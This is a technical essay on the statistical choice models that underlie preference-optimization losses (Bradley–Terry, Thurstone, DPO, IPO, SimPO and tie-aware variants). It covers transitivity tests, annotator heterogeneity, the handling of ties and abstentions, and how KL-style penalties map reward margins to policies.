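Developers who train with a loss that has a link function F assume that each response has a utility u, and that annotators choose A over B at the rate F(u(A) − u(B)). This formula combines several assumptions: each response has a single utility, only the difference between two utilities affects the choice, the random variation in people's choices always has the same shape, and the same F applies to every prompt and annotator. The Bradley–Terry model adds the assumption that F is the logistic function.

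The assumption that all annotators share one set of utilities fails most clearly. There is also strong evidence that choice depends on more than utility differences. Researchers have rarely tested the exact shape of the link between utility differences and choice probabilities, at least on comparisons of text.

Many preference datasets contain only two responses to each prompt, so they can't test the choice model. If annotators choose one response over the other at any rate between 0 and 1, some utility gap fits that rate. A test needs at least three responses to the same prompt and many choices between each pair.

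### A single utility for each response

If every response has one utility, the majority of annotators must choose the response with the higher utility in any pair. So if at least half choose A over B, and at least half choose B over C, at least half must also choose A over C. Psychologists call this condition weak stochastic transitivity.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce violations of transitivity. They ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, and a spinner showed the chances without numbers. Tversky expected some people to ignore a small difference in the chances and take the higher payoff, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. Eight of 18 Harvard students showed this pattern in a preliminary session. Over the next five weeks, those eight chose between each pair of gambles 20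 times.

A statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5 per cent level for five of the eight students. One student chose each gamble over the next in the series at least 75 per cent of the time, yet chose the first over the last only 15 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the student's choice rates for the four adjacent pairs imply a rate of 99.7 per cent for the first over the last. Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to find intransitive choices, so the experiment shows that people who choose this way exist but not how common they are.

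*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that even these choosers may be consistent. It describes an academic adviser who chooses between two of three meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place but starts from a different building each day of the week, so her preferences on any given day form a consistent ranking.

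In their mixture model, a person's ranking can change from one occasion to the next, but each choice follows some ranking. The model implies the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser's rates meet this limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Rates of 90, 90 and 70 per cent satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but exceed the limit, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found violations of the triangle inequality about as often as a 5 per cent test would produce them by chance.

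Twenty choices per pair are too few for a precise test, though. For the student described above, one of the sums is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, but its standard error is about 0.16.

Researchers still disagree about whether people's preferences are transitive. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants made 15 choices for each pair of artworks, brands or gambles, and most participants' choices fitted the mixture model. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they observed came from truly intransitive preferences, not noise.

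For preference losses, it matters little which side is right. The adviser is consistent each day, but no single set of utilities can reproduce her choices over the week, whichever increasing link function is used. A policy has only one implicit reward per response, so it cannot represent her choices either.

Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to find violations is also weak evidence that none exist. Toyoda therefore tests the hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so that rejecting it is evidence that the condition holds. With three responses and a 60 per cent majority in each pair, typical data reach the test's 5 per cent threshold only after about 105 choices per pair, whereas preference datasets usually have one.

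### Only the difference in utility counts

A single utility gives an order, but a link function requires more. In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu studied when choice probabilities depend only on utility differences. His quadruple condition concerns four options:

If P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D), then P(A over C) ≥ P(B over D).

The condition is necessary because if u(A) − u(B) is at least u(C) − u(D), then rearranging gives u(A) − u(C) at least u(B) − u(D). Debreu proved that it is also sufficient when the choice rates vary without gaps, a requirement similar to solvability in the KLST* axioms.

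Applying the condition to three options gives strong stochastic transitivity. If majorities choose A over B and B over C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) also lists a moderate form, in which the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the smaller of the two. Every model that applies a link function to utility differences implies the strong form.

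People could plausibly break this rule. Suppose annotators split evenly between responses A and B, which differ in style. Someone then corrects a typing error in A to produce A+, and nearly everyone, say 94 per cent, chooses A+ over A. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires at least 94 per cent to choose A+ over B. But correcting a typing error would hardly change anyone's mind about style, so only 52 per cent might choose A+ over B.

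The experimental evidence fits this intuition. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a review by Rieskamp and colleagues found little evidence against weak stochastic transitivity but plenty against the strong form. The article also cites Tversky and Russo's proof that the strong form is equivalent to independence between alternatives. This means that if A is chosen over one alternative at least as often as B is, the same must hold for every other alternative. The typing error example breaks this rule too. A is chosen over B half the time, as a copy of B would be, but over A+ only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for B.

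Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the strong form without assuming a particular link. They asked seven open-weight language models to choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city had more inhabitants and which isotope had the longer half-life. They then fitted the best increasing curve to each set of choices and simulated how large the violations would be from sampling error alone.

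The observed violations were significantly larger for every model and task, even with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. The median excess, on the scale of choice probabilities, varied greatly, from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. The test approximates each item's utility by its average win rate. This approximation could account for the smallest excesses, but the larger ones are hard to explain that way.

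These results are for language models, not people, but they matter for training because developers often use models as annotators. Intermittent factual errors can break a link as easily as conflicts of values can. On the city task, for example, DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes ranked Denver third among the 50 cities and sometimes 41st.

### Where the normal and logistic curves come from

The usual explanation for a link is a random utility model. An annotator's valuation of each response is a fixed part plus random noise, and the annotator chooses the response with the higher total. Thurstone proposed this in 1927, with normally distributed noise. If the noise terms are independent and each has variance one half, their difference is standard normal and the link is Φ.

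Thurstone's original theory was more general than the version with a fixed link, because it allowed the noise to differ between options and to be correlated. Correlated noise explains the typing error example, because A and A+ share nearly everything that makes opinions of them vary. Suppose correcting the error adds 0.05 to A's utility. If B's noise is independent and 50 per cent of annotators choose A over B, then 52 per cent choose A+ over B. But if the noise terms of A and A+ have a correlation of 0.999, the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.032, and 94 per cent choose A+ over A.

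Noise whose shape differs between responses can even cause cycles. Suppose A's total value is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine. A fixed link therefore depends on people having utilities and on the noise having the same shape for every response.

The logistic curve comes from Gumbel noise, which has the cumulative curve exp(−e^(−x)). One way to generate it is to take minus the logarithm of a waiting time from a clock that rings at random, once per minute on average. Adding a utility u to the noise is equivalent to making the clock ring e^u times as often. The response with the highest total is then the one whose clock rings first. For two responses, the probability that A's clock does so is

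e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B))) = σ(u(A) − u(B)).

With more than two responses, the denominator becomes the sum over all of them. R. Duncan Luce derived this formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice, which implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B does not depend on what else is available. For pairs, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

In 1977, John Yellott showed that among random utility models with independent noise of the same shape, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom for choices among three or more options. He also gave a reason for choosing Gumbel noise. Suppose someone offers you coffee, tea or milk, and then offers k identical cups of each. The extra cups should not change how often you choose coffee. If every cup has its own independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The highest of k Gumbel values also follows a Gumbel distribution,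 shifted by ln k, and because the shift is the same for every drink, the choice probabilities stay the same.

Pairwise choices cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel, because the difference between two noise terms is also logistic for at least one symmetric distribution. DPO's choice model requires only that this difference be logistic, so it is compatible with several accounts of how annotators choose.

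The choice between these accounts matters when annotators pick from a longer list. Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example about recordings of classical music, and the same problem arises with text. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, and a developer adds a close paraphrase of A to the list. Under Luce's axiom, each response then gets one third of the choices, so B loses a third of its supporters. It would be more natural for A and its paraphrase to share A's half. The Plackett–Luce model, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, uses Luce's formula at each position in the ranking, so it has the same problem. The problem does not arise in a dataset of separate pairs, so it cannot be detected there.

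### The noise behind IPO's straight line

If a link can be produced by two noise terms, it is the cumulative distribution function of their difference. IPO's link rises linearly from 0 at −½ to 1 at ½, so the difference would have to be uniform on that interval. The difference between two independent noise terms with the same distribution is never uniform.

To see why, call the terms X and Y and consider the average of cos(3π(X − Y)). Expanding the cosine, and using the fact that X and Y are independent and alike, gives

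[average of cos(3πX)]² + [average of sin(3πX)]².

This average cannot be negative. But for a difference that is uniform between −½ and ½, it is −2/(3π), or about −0.21, which is a contradiction. With three or more responses, letting the noise differ in shape between responses doesn't help, because independence alone leads to a similar contradiction.

IPO's straight-line link can still describe human choice, because the noise may come from the comparison rather than the individual responses. Suppose all annotators agree on the utilities but have different biases towards the left or right side of the screen, so each needs a different utility gap before choosing A. If these thresholds are spread evenly between −½ and ½, 80 per cent of annotators choose A when the gap is 0.3, as IPO's link requires.

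IPO's choice rates could also come from a population in which each person has a fixed ranking. On IPO's line, the sum in the triangle inequality is always one half, below the limit of 1. For up to five responses, satisfying the inequality guarantees that some mixture of rankings produces the observed rates. For example, rates of 70 per cent for A over B, 70 per cent for B over C and 90 per cent for A over C lie on the line and fit a population in which 50 per cent rank the responses ABC, 20 per cent ACB, 20 per cent BAC and 10 per cent CBA.

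The table gives the random utility reading of the main links from earlier sections.

| Loss | Difference between the noise terms | Possible with independent noise of one shape? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | yes, for example Gumbel |
| −ln Φ(z) | standard normal | yes, normal |
| Exponential loss | logistic, half as wide | yes, Gumbel at half the scale |
| IPO | uniform from −½ to ½ | no |
| Label-smoothed DPO, ε = 0.1 | logistic, cut off at ±2.197 | no |
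| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | logistic in 80 per cent of choices, a coin toss in the rest | only as a limit, with rare but enormous noise values |

Label-smoothed DPO fails for much the same reason as IPO, which is the sudden cut-off at each end. The interpretation of robust DPO follows from its link, since a 10 per cent chance of recording the wrong answer has the same effect as choosing by coin toss in 20 per cent of cases. Chawla and colleagues use the same formula for language models that say they are choosing at random.

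### Testing the shape of the curve

Bradley–Terry has a precise test of its own, the product rule. For any three responses,

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

If three annotators judge one pair each, the left side is the probability that their votes form the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A", and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Bradley–Terry therefore allows cycles but requires both directions to be equally likely. In the earlier example with rates of 80, 80 and 94 per cent, each direction has a probability of 3.8 per cent, or 7.5 per cent in total. If annotators chose at random, the total would be 25 per cent.

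This makes published cycle rates hard to interpret. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, language models acting as judges had cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. Ordinary Bradley–Terry noise could produce any of these rates. A count of cycles in each direction would be more informative than the total.

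Even the right test requires a lot of data to distinguish similar curves. If 80 per cent choose A over B and 80 per cent choose B over C, Bradley–Terry predicts that 94.1 per cent choose A over C, and Thurstone's model predicts 95.4 per cent. A researcher would need about 1,400 choices between A and C for this gap to equal two standard errors, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

*On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) found that the normal and logistic curves are practically interchangeable in regression, with coefficients under the normal curve about 0.625 times those under the logistic one. After this rescaling, the curves differ noticeably only when annotators are nearly unanimous. Where the logistic curve predicts one dissenter in 100, the normal curve predicts about one in 490.

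*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a dataset that shows how little can be learned about the link from ordinary choice data. At the Vienna University of Economics, 303 students compared six foreign universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester. When "no preference" answers are excluded, the majority choices form a consistent order, with London first and Stockholm last. Of the 20 possible triples, 18 satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and the other two violate it by no more than sampling error would explain.

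Both Bradley–Terry and IPO's straight line fit these 15 comparisons well. The chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual votes, is about 7 for Bradley–Terry and 6 for the straight line. With 10 degrees of freedom, a correct model would typically score around 10. The same students answered all the questions, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they give no reason to prefer either link. The links differ most near unanimity, and the data include no results there, since the most lopsided was 88 per cent for London over Stockholm.

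The students' answers also show that Bradley–Terry can describe a real population well. But the students compared six familiar places on the same general question. Comparisons of text involve thousands of unrelated prompts, and a good fit on one kind of choice does not carry over to another.

### One link for every prompt and annotator

Even if every annotator follows Bradley–Terry, the population as a whole need not. Suppose one third of annotators have a utility gap of +6 in favour of A, and two thirds have a gap of −1.5. The average gap is +1, which corresponds to a 73 per cent probability of choosing A. But the first group chooses A 99.8 per cent of the time and the second 18.2 per cent, so A wins only about 45 per cent of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives a gap of −0.18, the opposite sign from the average gap. The first group's strong preference has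 limited effect on the pooled choices because a choice probability can't exceed 1.

Data on this pair alone can't reveal the mixture, since a gap of −0.18 fits the 45 per cent perfectly, but adding a third response can. Suppose half of annotators see clear differences, with a gap of 3 between A and B and another between B and C, while the other half are indifferent. Overall, 73 per cent choose A over B, and the same share choose B over C. Bradley–Terry then predicts that 88 per cent choose A over C, but the actual figure is 75 per cent, because the indifferent half still splits evenly.

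Annotators disagree in practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large preference-dataset project, reports agreement rates for purely human annotation of 81 per cent on objective items and 76 per cent on subjective ones. But disagreement does not show that people have different utilities. If 80 per cent of annotators always choose A and 20 per cent always choose B, two random annotators agree 68 per cent of the time. The figure is the same if every annotator chooses A with a probability of 0.8. To distinguish these cases, one must ask the same person twice. In the first population everyone repeats their answer, while in the second only 68 per cent do.

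Few datasets include such repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for them in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

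In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 such pairs. Some of those prompts differed in meaning, but in the 281 cases where the prompts were equivalent, the ratings still differed by more than 15 points 29 per cent of the time and by more than 30 points 17 per cent of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

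These ratings show that one person's judgements can vary a great deal, but because they are not choices, they don't show how often an annotator would reverse a comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a random utility model may describe some of this variation well, as when an annotator weighs different considerations on different days, but that it should not be applied to people who have no opinion or who react to the wording.

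Some annotators are also more consistent than others. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. Careless answers on a bounded scale could produce the same pattern if most prompts were clearly harmful, because there would be more room to err downwards than upwards. Under either explanation, a single noise distribution does not fit all annotators.

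Differences in noise between prompts are harder to detect. On a single prompt, doubling the noise has the same effect on choices as halving every utility gap, so comparisons cannot separate the two. Suppose a factual question and a question of taste have the same utility gap of 1.386 between their answers, but the noise is three times as wide for the question of taste. If 80 per cent of annotators choose the better answer to the factual question, only 61 per cent do so for the question of taste, and a logistic link shared by both prompts assigns the latter a gap of 0.46. Assuming one link for all prompts is therefore partly a convention about the unit of utility.

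Different values are easier to recognise when people compare many of the same items. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models divided the choices into three orderings, with shares of 59, 26 and 15 per cent. The largest favours protecting children and pregnant women. The second favours protecting law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The analysis assigns choices, not people, to the orderings, so it cannot show whether different people follow different orderings or the same person switches between them.

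Pairwise records often can't settle such questions. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying the types of annotator in a mixed population requires rankings of at least three responses. Suppose half the population ranks three responses ABC and the other half CBA. Annotators then split 50 to 50 on every pair, as they would in a population where all six rankings were equally common. The two populations can be told apart if each annotator ranks all three responses. In the first, everyone who puts A above B also puts B above C, while in the second only one in three does.

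## What if annotators may call a tie or decline to choose?

In nearly all the choice models discussed so far, the probabilities of choosing A and B add up to one, so an annotator who sees no difference between two responses cannot say so. Bradley–Terry gives each of two equally good responses a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, whether annotators hold opposite views or pick at random.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *TODO* that ties are common in preference datasets. Their example is two responses that GPT-4 scored 8.5 each and that differ only in format and the order of the story.

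Developers usually remove ties before training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers paired the response that a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, which leaves out close pairs. Chatbot leaderboards also have to handle ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes rankings that give ties their own weight or leave them out, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side.

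Other datasets don't let annotators call a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that annotators who would have called a tie choose at random instead, and argues that this distorts the learned strength of preference. The size and direction of the distortion depend on how ties arise.

### Two models of a tie

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the main idea to Glenn and David, who added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960. Rao and Kupper did the same with the logistic curve in 1967. In their model, an annotator perceives the reward gap z plus some noise, and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α. The choice probabilities are then

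P(A chosen) = σ(z − α) and P(B chosen) = σ(−z − α).

A tie takes the remaining probability, which with ν = e^α works out as

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(z − α) σ(−z − α).

In 1970 Davidson started instead from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of A against B stay at e^z even if annotators may call a tie. The Rao–Kupper model violates this. Davidson kept it and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities, so that A, B and a tie have probabilities in the ratio

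e^(z/2) : e^(−z/2) : 2ν.

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, which makes equally good responses tie half the time in both. If A's reward is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.386, the models predict:

| Model | A chosen | B chosen | Tie | A's share of the choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.800 | 0.200 | none | 0.80 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.571 | 0.077 | 0.352 | 0.88 |
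| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.80 |

*Interpretable Feature Discovery* calls Davidson's model gated: annotators in effect decide whether to choose, and those who do choose follow Bradley–Terry. In the Rao–Kupper model, the threshold removes close calls, so the remaining choices are more lopsided.

This difference determines what happens when a developer removes the ties and trains with DPO. The true reward gap is still 1.386, but DPO's best margin is:

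| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper annotators | Davidson annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2.005 | 1.386 |
| Split evenly, or forced and decided by coin toss | 1.084 | 0.693 |

Dropping ties wastes data but doesn't bias the estimated utility gap under Davidson's model, whereas it overstates the gap by 45 per cent under Rao and Kupper's. Forcing a choice shrinks the estimated gap under both models. The Bradley–Terry fit to the Vienna students' choices left out "no preference" answers, so it measures their utilities correctly only if ties arise as Davidson's model assumes.

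### Putting ties into DPO's loss

Chen and colleagues replace Bradley–Terry with each of these models and keep DPO's implicit reward. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded outcome, whether a choice or a tie. For a choice, the loss is −ln σ(z − α) in the Rao–Kupper version (DPO-RK) and ln(1 + e^(−z) + 2νe^(−z/2)) in the Davidson version (DPO-D). In both versions, a tie pulls the margin towards zero, whether it is positive or negative.

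For their translation experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each source sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual language model, and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs for Chinese to English and 800 for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with DPO on human comparisons and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties.

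Training ordinary DPO on the tied pairs as well as the clear ones worsened its results at nearly every distance from the reference policy. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same mixture, performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference policy.

Chen and colleagues also measured the margins on unseen Chinese–English pairs, half of them tied. They classified a pair as a tie if the model gave a tie a higher probability than either choice. With their settings of ν, this happens when the margin is within 0.85 of zero under Rao and Kupper's model and within 1.39 under Davidson's. The figures below are for β = 0.1, with standard deviations after the ± signs:

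| Loss and training data | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, tied pairs | Accuracy, Rao–Kupper rule | Accuracy, Davidson rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 73.1% | – |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | – | 73.8% |

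A model trained with DPO on pairs with a clear winner is overconfident about ties. Its typical margin on tied pairs is 13, which implies odds of more than 400,000 to one in favor of one of two translations of nearly equal quality. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same problem in reward models for generated video, where Bradley–Terry often produces a sizeable reward gap between tied videos, and uses a tie-aware loss instead.

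These experiments say little about how people tie, because no annotator called a tie in them. They also don't show that DPO needs a model with three outcomes. With ν at 1, Davidson's probabilities for A, B and a tie are

σ(z/2)², σ(−z/2)² and 2σ(z/2)σ(−z/2).

This is what two independent Bradley–Terry votes at half the gap would produce, with a split vote counting as a tie. DPO-D is then ordinary DPO with β halved, in which each choice counts twice and each tie counts once as "A chosen" and once as "B chosen". Chen and colleagues tried a range of values for β, so the halving can't explain the better results, which leaves the labelling as the explanation. For ordinary DPO on the translation data, they labelled the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner of a tied pair, while in DPO-D each translation in effect counted as the winner once. The halved scale would also explain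 why DPO-D's average margin on clear pairs is about twice that of DPO with the same data.

The published version of the paper, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), adds results showing improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's conference slides, a tie in mathematics was a random pair of solutions to a problem that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts, and a tie in translation was a pair of translations that different quality measures ranked differently.

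Other researchers deliberately add balanced ties to ordinary DPO. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* proposes collecting pairs of answers of equal value and labelling them at random or in both directions, without changing the loss. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a model may learn to favour length for its own sake if longer answers tend to win in the data, and adding ties between long and short answers of equal quality counteracts this.

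But according to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), randomly labelled ties reduce the effect of such a feature without removing it, because the original pairs still favour it. The paper's remedy is to label every tie against the favoured style, with a weight that cancels the bias at the start of training. These labels correct the data and no longer estimate how often anyone would choose a response.

### SimPO's margin term

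SimPO's loss is φ(z) = −ln σ(z − γ), where γ is the constant it subtracts from the margin z. SimPO otherwise differs from DPO only in how it computes z.

Zhou and colleagues offer a justification for γ in their Lemma 5.3. Adding a constant to one of the two partial losses of a proper loss keeps the whole loss proper and shifts its canonical link. They conclude that SimPO fits their framework whenever γ is not negative. The resulting choice model is F(z) = σ(z − γ), in which the two choice probabilities sum to less than one and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. These are the Rao–Kupper choice probabilities with γ as the threshold. At γ = 1 and equal scores, annotators choose each response 26.9 per cent of the time and abstain the other 46.2 per cent.

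This model violates the KLST* axioms it is supposed to satisfy. The axioms require that annotators never abstain between two copies of the same option, so F(0) must be one half, but here it is 0.269. When γ is above zero, annotators have some chance of abstaining on every comparison, however large the gap. The model satisfies the conclusion of Zhou and colleagues' theorem, that F(z) + F(−z) is at most one, but not its premises.

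A more practical objection is that SimPO trains only on recorded choices. The slope of its loss is −σ(γ − z), and the slope test gives

F(z) = σ(z + γ) / (σ(z + γ) + σ(γ − z)).

This link rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies F(−z) = 1 − F(z), so it describes annotators who always choose. With η at 0.8 and γ at 1, setting F(z) = 0.8 gives the equation

(e^z)² − 8.15e^z − 4 = 0.

Its positive solution is e^z ≈ 8.62, so the best margin is 2.154. If annotators followed the abstention model with that margin, 76.0 per cent would choose A, 4.1 per cent would choose B and 19.9 per cent would abstain. A would then have 95 per cent of the recorded choices instead of 80 per cent.

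We can also ask which reward gap would lead such annotators to produce a recorded majority of 80 per cent. With the threshold at 1, the answer depends on what happened to the ties:

| Source of the margin | Margin for an 80 per cent majority |
|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper annotators, ties dropped | 0.966 |
| Bradley–Terry annotators, as in DPO | 1.386 |
| Rao–Kupper annotators, ties decided by coin toss | 1.68 |
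| SimPO's best margin | 2.154 |

If the developer dropped the ties, the true gap is smaller than DPO's margin, and SimPO makes the margin larger still. If annotators had to choose, the true gap is larger than DPO's margin but smaller than SimPO's.

The lemma does not apply to SimPO's loss because the lemma adds the constant to only one of the two partial losses, while SimPO applies its constant to whichever response won. Sports statisticians use a constant like the lemma's to represent home advantage, which always belongs to the same team. Zhou and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 has the same limitation, since the constructed loss differs from the one used in training.

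Ties can close the gap. In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability of a tie is a constant times the product of the two choice probabilities. Its negative logarithm is therefore

−ln σ(z − γ) − ln σ(−z − γ) + constant,

which is SimPO's loss for "A chosen" plus its loss for "B chosen". A developer who keeps the margin term and enters every tie once in each direction is fitting the Rao–Kupper model exactly. In the example, annotators with a true gap of 0.966 choose A 49.1 per cent of the time, choose B 12.3 per cent of the time and call a tie in the other 38.6 per cent. With the ties included, the best margin is 0.966, as it should be.

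If the ties are lost but the threshold is known, the developer can instead divide σ(z − γ) by σ(z − γ) + σ(−z − γ), the probability that the annotator chooses at all, before taking the logarithm. SimPO does neither. Chen and colleagues note that DPO-RK trained only on clear pairs matches ODPO, another DPO variant, with a fixed offset, so that version of ODPO has the same limitation.

Without ties, SimPO's loss is still probability-recovering. At γ = 1, the margin that minimizes the loss is 0.074 for a 51 per cent majority and 5.59 for a 99 per cent majority, compared with 0.040 and 4.60 for DPO. The margin term thus implies annotators who respond less to small reward gaps than Bradley–Terry annotators do, but never abstain.

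### Indifference, incomparability and rejection

An annotator who declines to choose may find the two responses equally good, be unable to weigh their different merits against each other, or think neither is acceptable. A single "no preference" button records all three as the same answer.

A small improvement to one response should usually break a tie if annotators are indifferent between the two, but not if they find them incomparable. Take the earlier example of A+, the corrected version of A that 94 per cent choose over A, and suppose that annotators call a tie between A and B half the time. If A and B have the same utility, A+ has the same lead over B as over A, so the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3 predicts that 94 per cent choose A+ over B and about 5 per cent call a tie. But if annotators abstained because one response was funny and the other thorough, correcting a typo would hardly help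 them decide, and about half would still abstain.

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models fit indifference. Chen's ties between equally correct solutions are close to indifference, while ties between translations that measures rank differently look more like incomparability, but the loss pulls implicit rewards together in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues allow abstention with incomparable options in mind, such as two keynote speakers with very different profiles. But in their theorem, the abstention rate is 1 − F(z) − F(−z), which depends only on the utility gap z. Two pairs with the same gap must have the same rate, however similar or different the options in each pair are. And because the axioms make F(0) one half, annotators never abstain between options of equal utility, even if they have nothing in common.

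Economists usually handle refusals with an outside option, such as buying nothing, which has a utility of its own. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) applies this to reward models by letting annotators reject every response and setting the reward for rejection to zero. With Gumbel noise, the probability of rejecting both A and B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

When response A has a reward of 1.386 and response B has a reward of 0, annotators reject both 17 per cent of the time. When both rewards are 3 lower, they reject both 80 per cent of the time. A wins 80 per cent of the remaining choices in either case, so only the rejections show the overall level of the rewards. KTO's approval labels can show it in a similar way.

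Rejection is easily confused with a tie. *EmoPrefer* (2025) ranks models with a formula in which models of strengths θ₁ and θ₂ tie with probability c/(θ₁ + θ₂ + c), where c is a constant. This formula describes rejection, with c as the strength of the outside option. If c = 1, two models of strength 4 tie 11 per cent of the time and two of strength ¼ tie 67 per cent of the time, although the models in each pair are evenly matched. Under Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's, the two pairs would tie equally often.

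Zhou and colleagues decide against using an outside option because it adds a third, global utility to what they see as a local difficulty in comparing two responses. It also removes the shortcut DPO depends on, in which β log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The probability that an annotator rejects both responses depends on the rewards themselves, not only on their difference, so a direct loss that used rejections would have to estimate β log Z for every prompt.

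## Does a correct choice model also give the right policy?

A loss can recover exactly how often people choose one response over another and still produce an undesirable policy. The choice probability determines only the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards, and the margin's effect on the policy depends on how that reward is defined.

In DPO, this formula comes from the KL penalty. Using a different penalty changes the formula but not the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic link or the log loss.

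### Other penalties, other margins

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) worked out the general case, which they call f-DPO, in *Beyond Reverse KL*. Their penalty is the average of f(ρ) over responses drawn from the reference policy, where ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(ρ) = ρ ln ρ gives the usual KL penalty.

Suppose we move a sliver of probability from one response to another. The penalised objective then changes in proportion to the difference between their values of r(y) − βf′(ρ). At the best policy no such move can help, so this quantity must be the same for every response:

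r(y) = βf′(ρ) + constant.

The constant cancels from reward differences, as β log Z does in DPO. To see what the penalty changes, take a prompt with only two responses, a reference probability of one half for each, β at 1, and 80 per cent of annotators choosing A. The reward gap is ln 4 in every row:

| Penalty | f′(ρ), up to a constant | Best policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| KL, as in DPO | ln ρ | 0.80 |
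| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ln(2ρ/(1 + ρ)) | 0.90 |
| Forward KL, which swaps policy and reference | −1/ρ | 0.76 |
| χ² plus KL | ρ + ln ρ | 0.67 |

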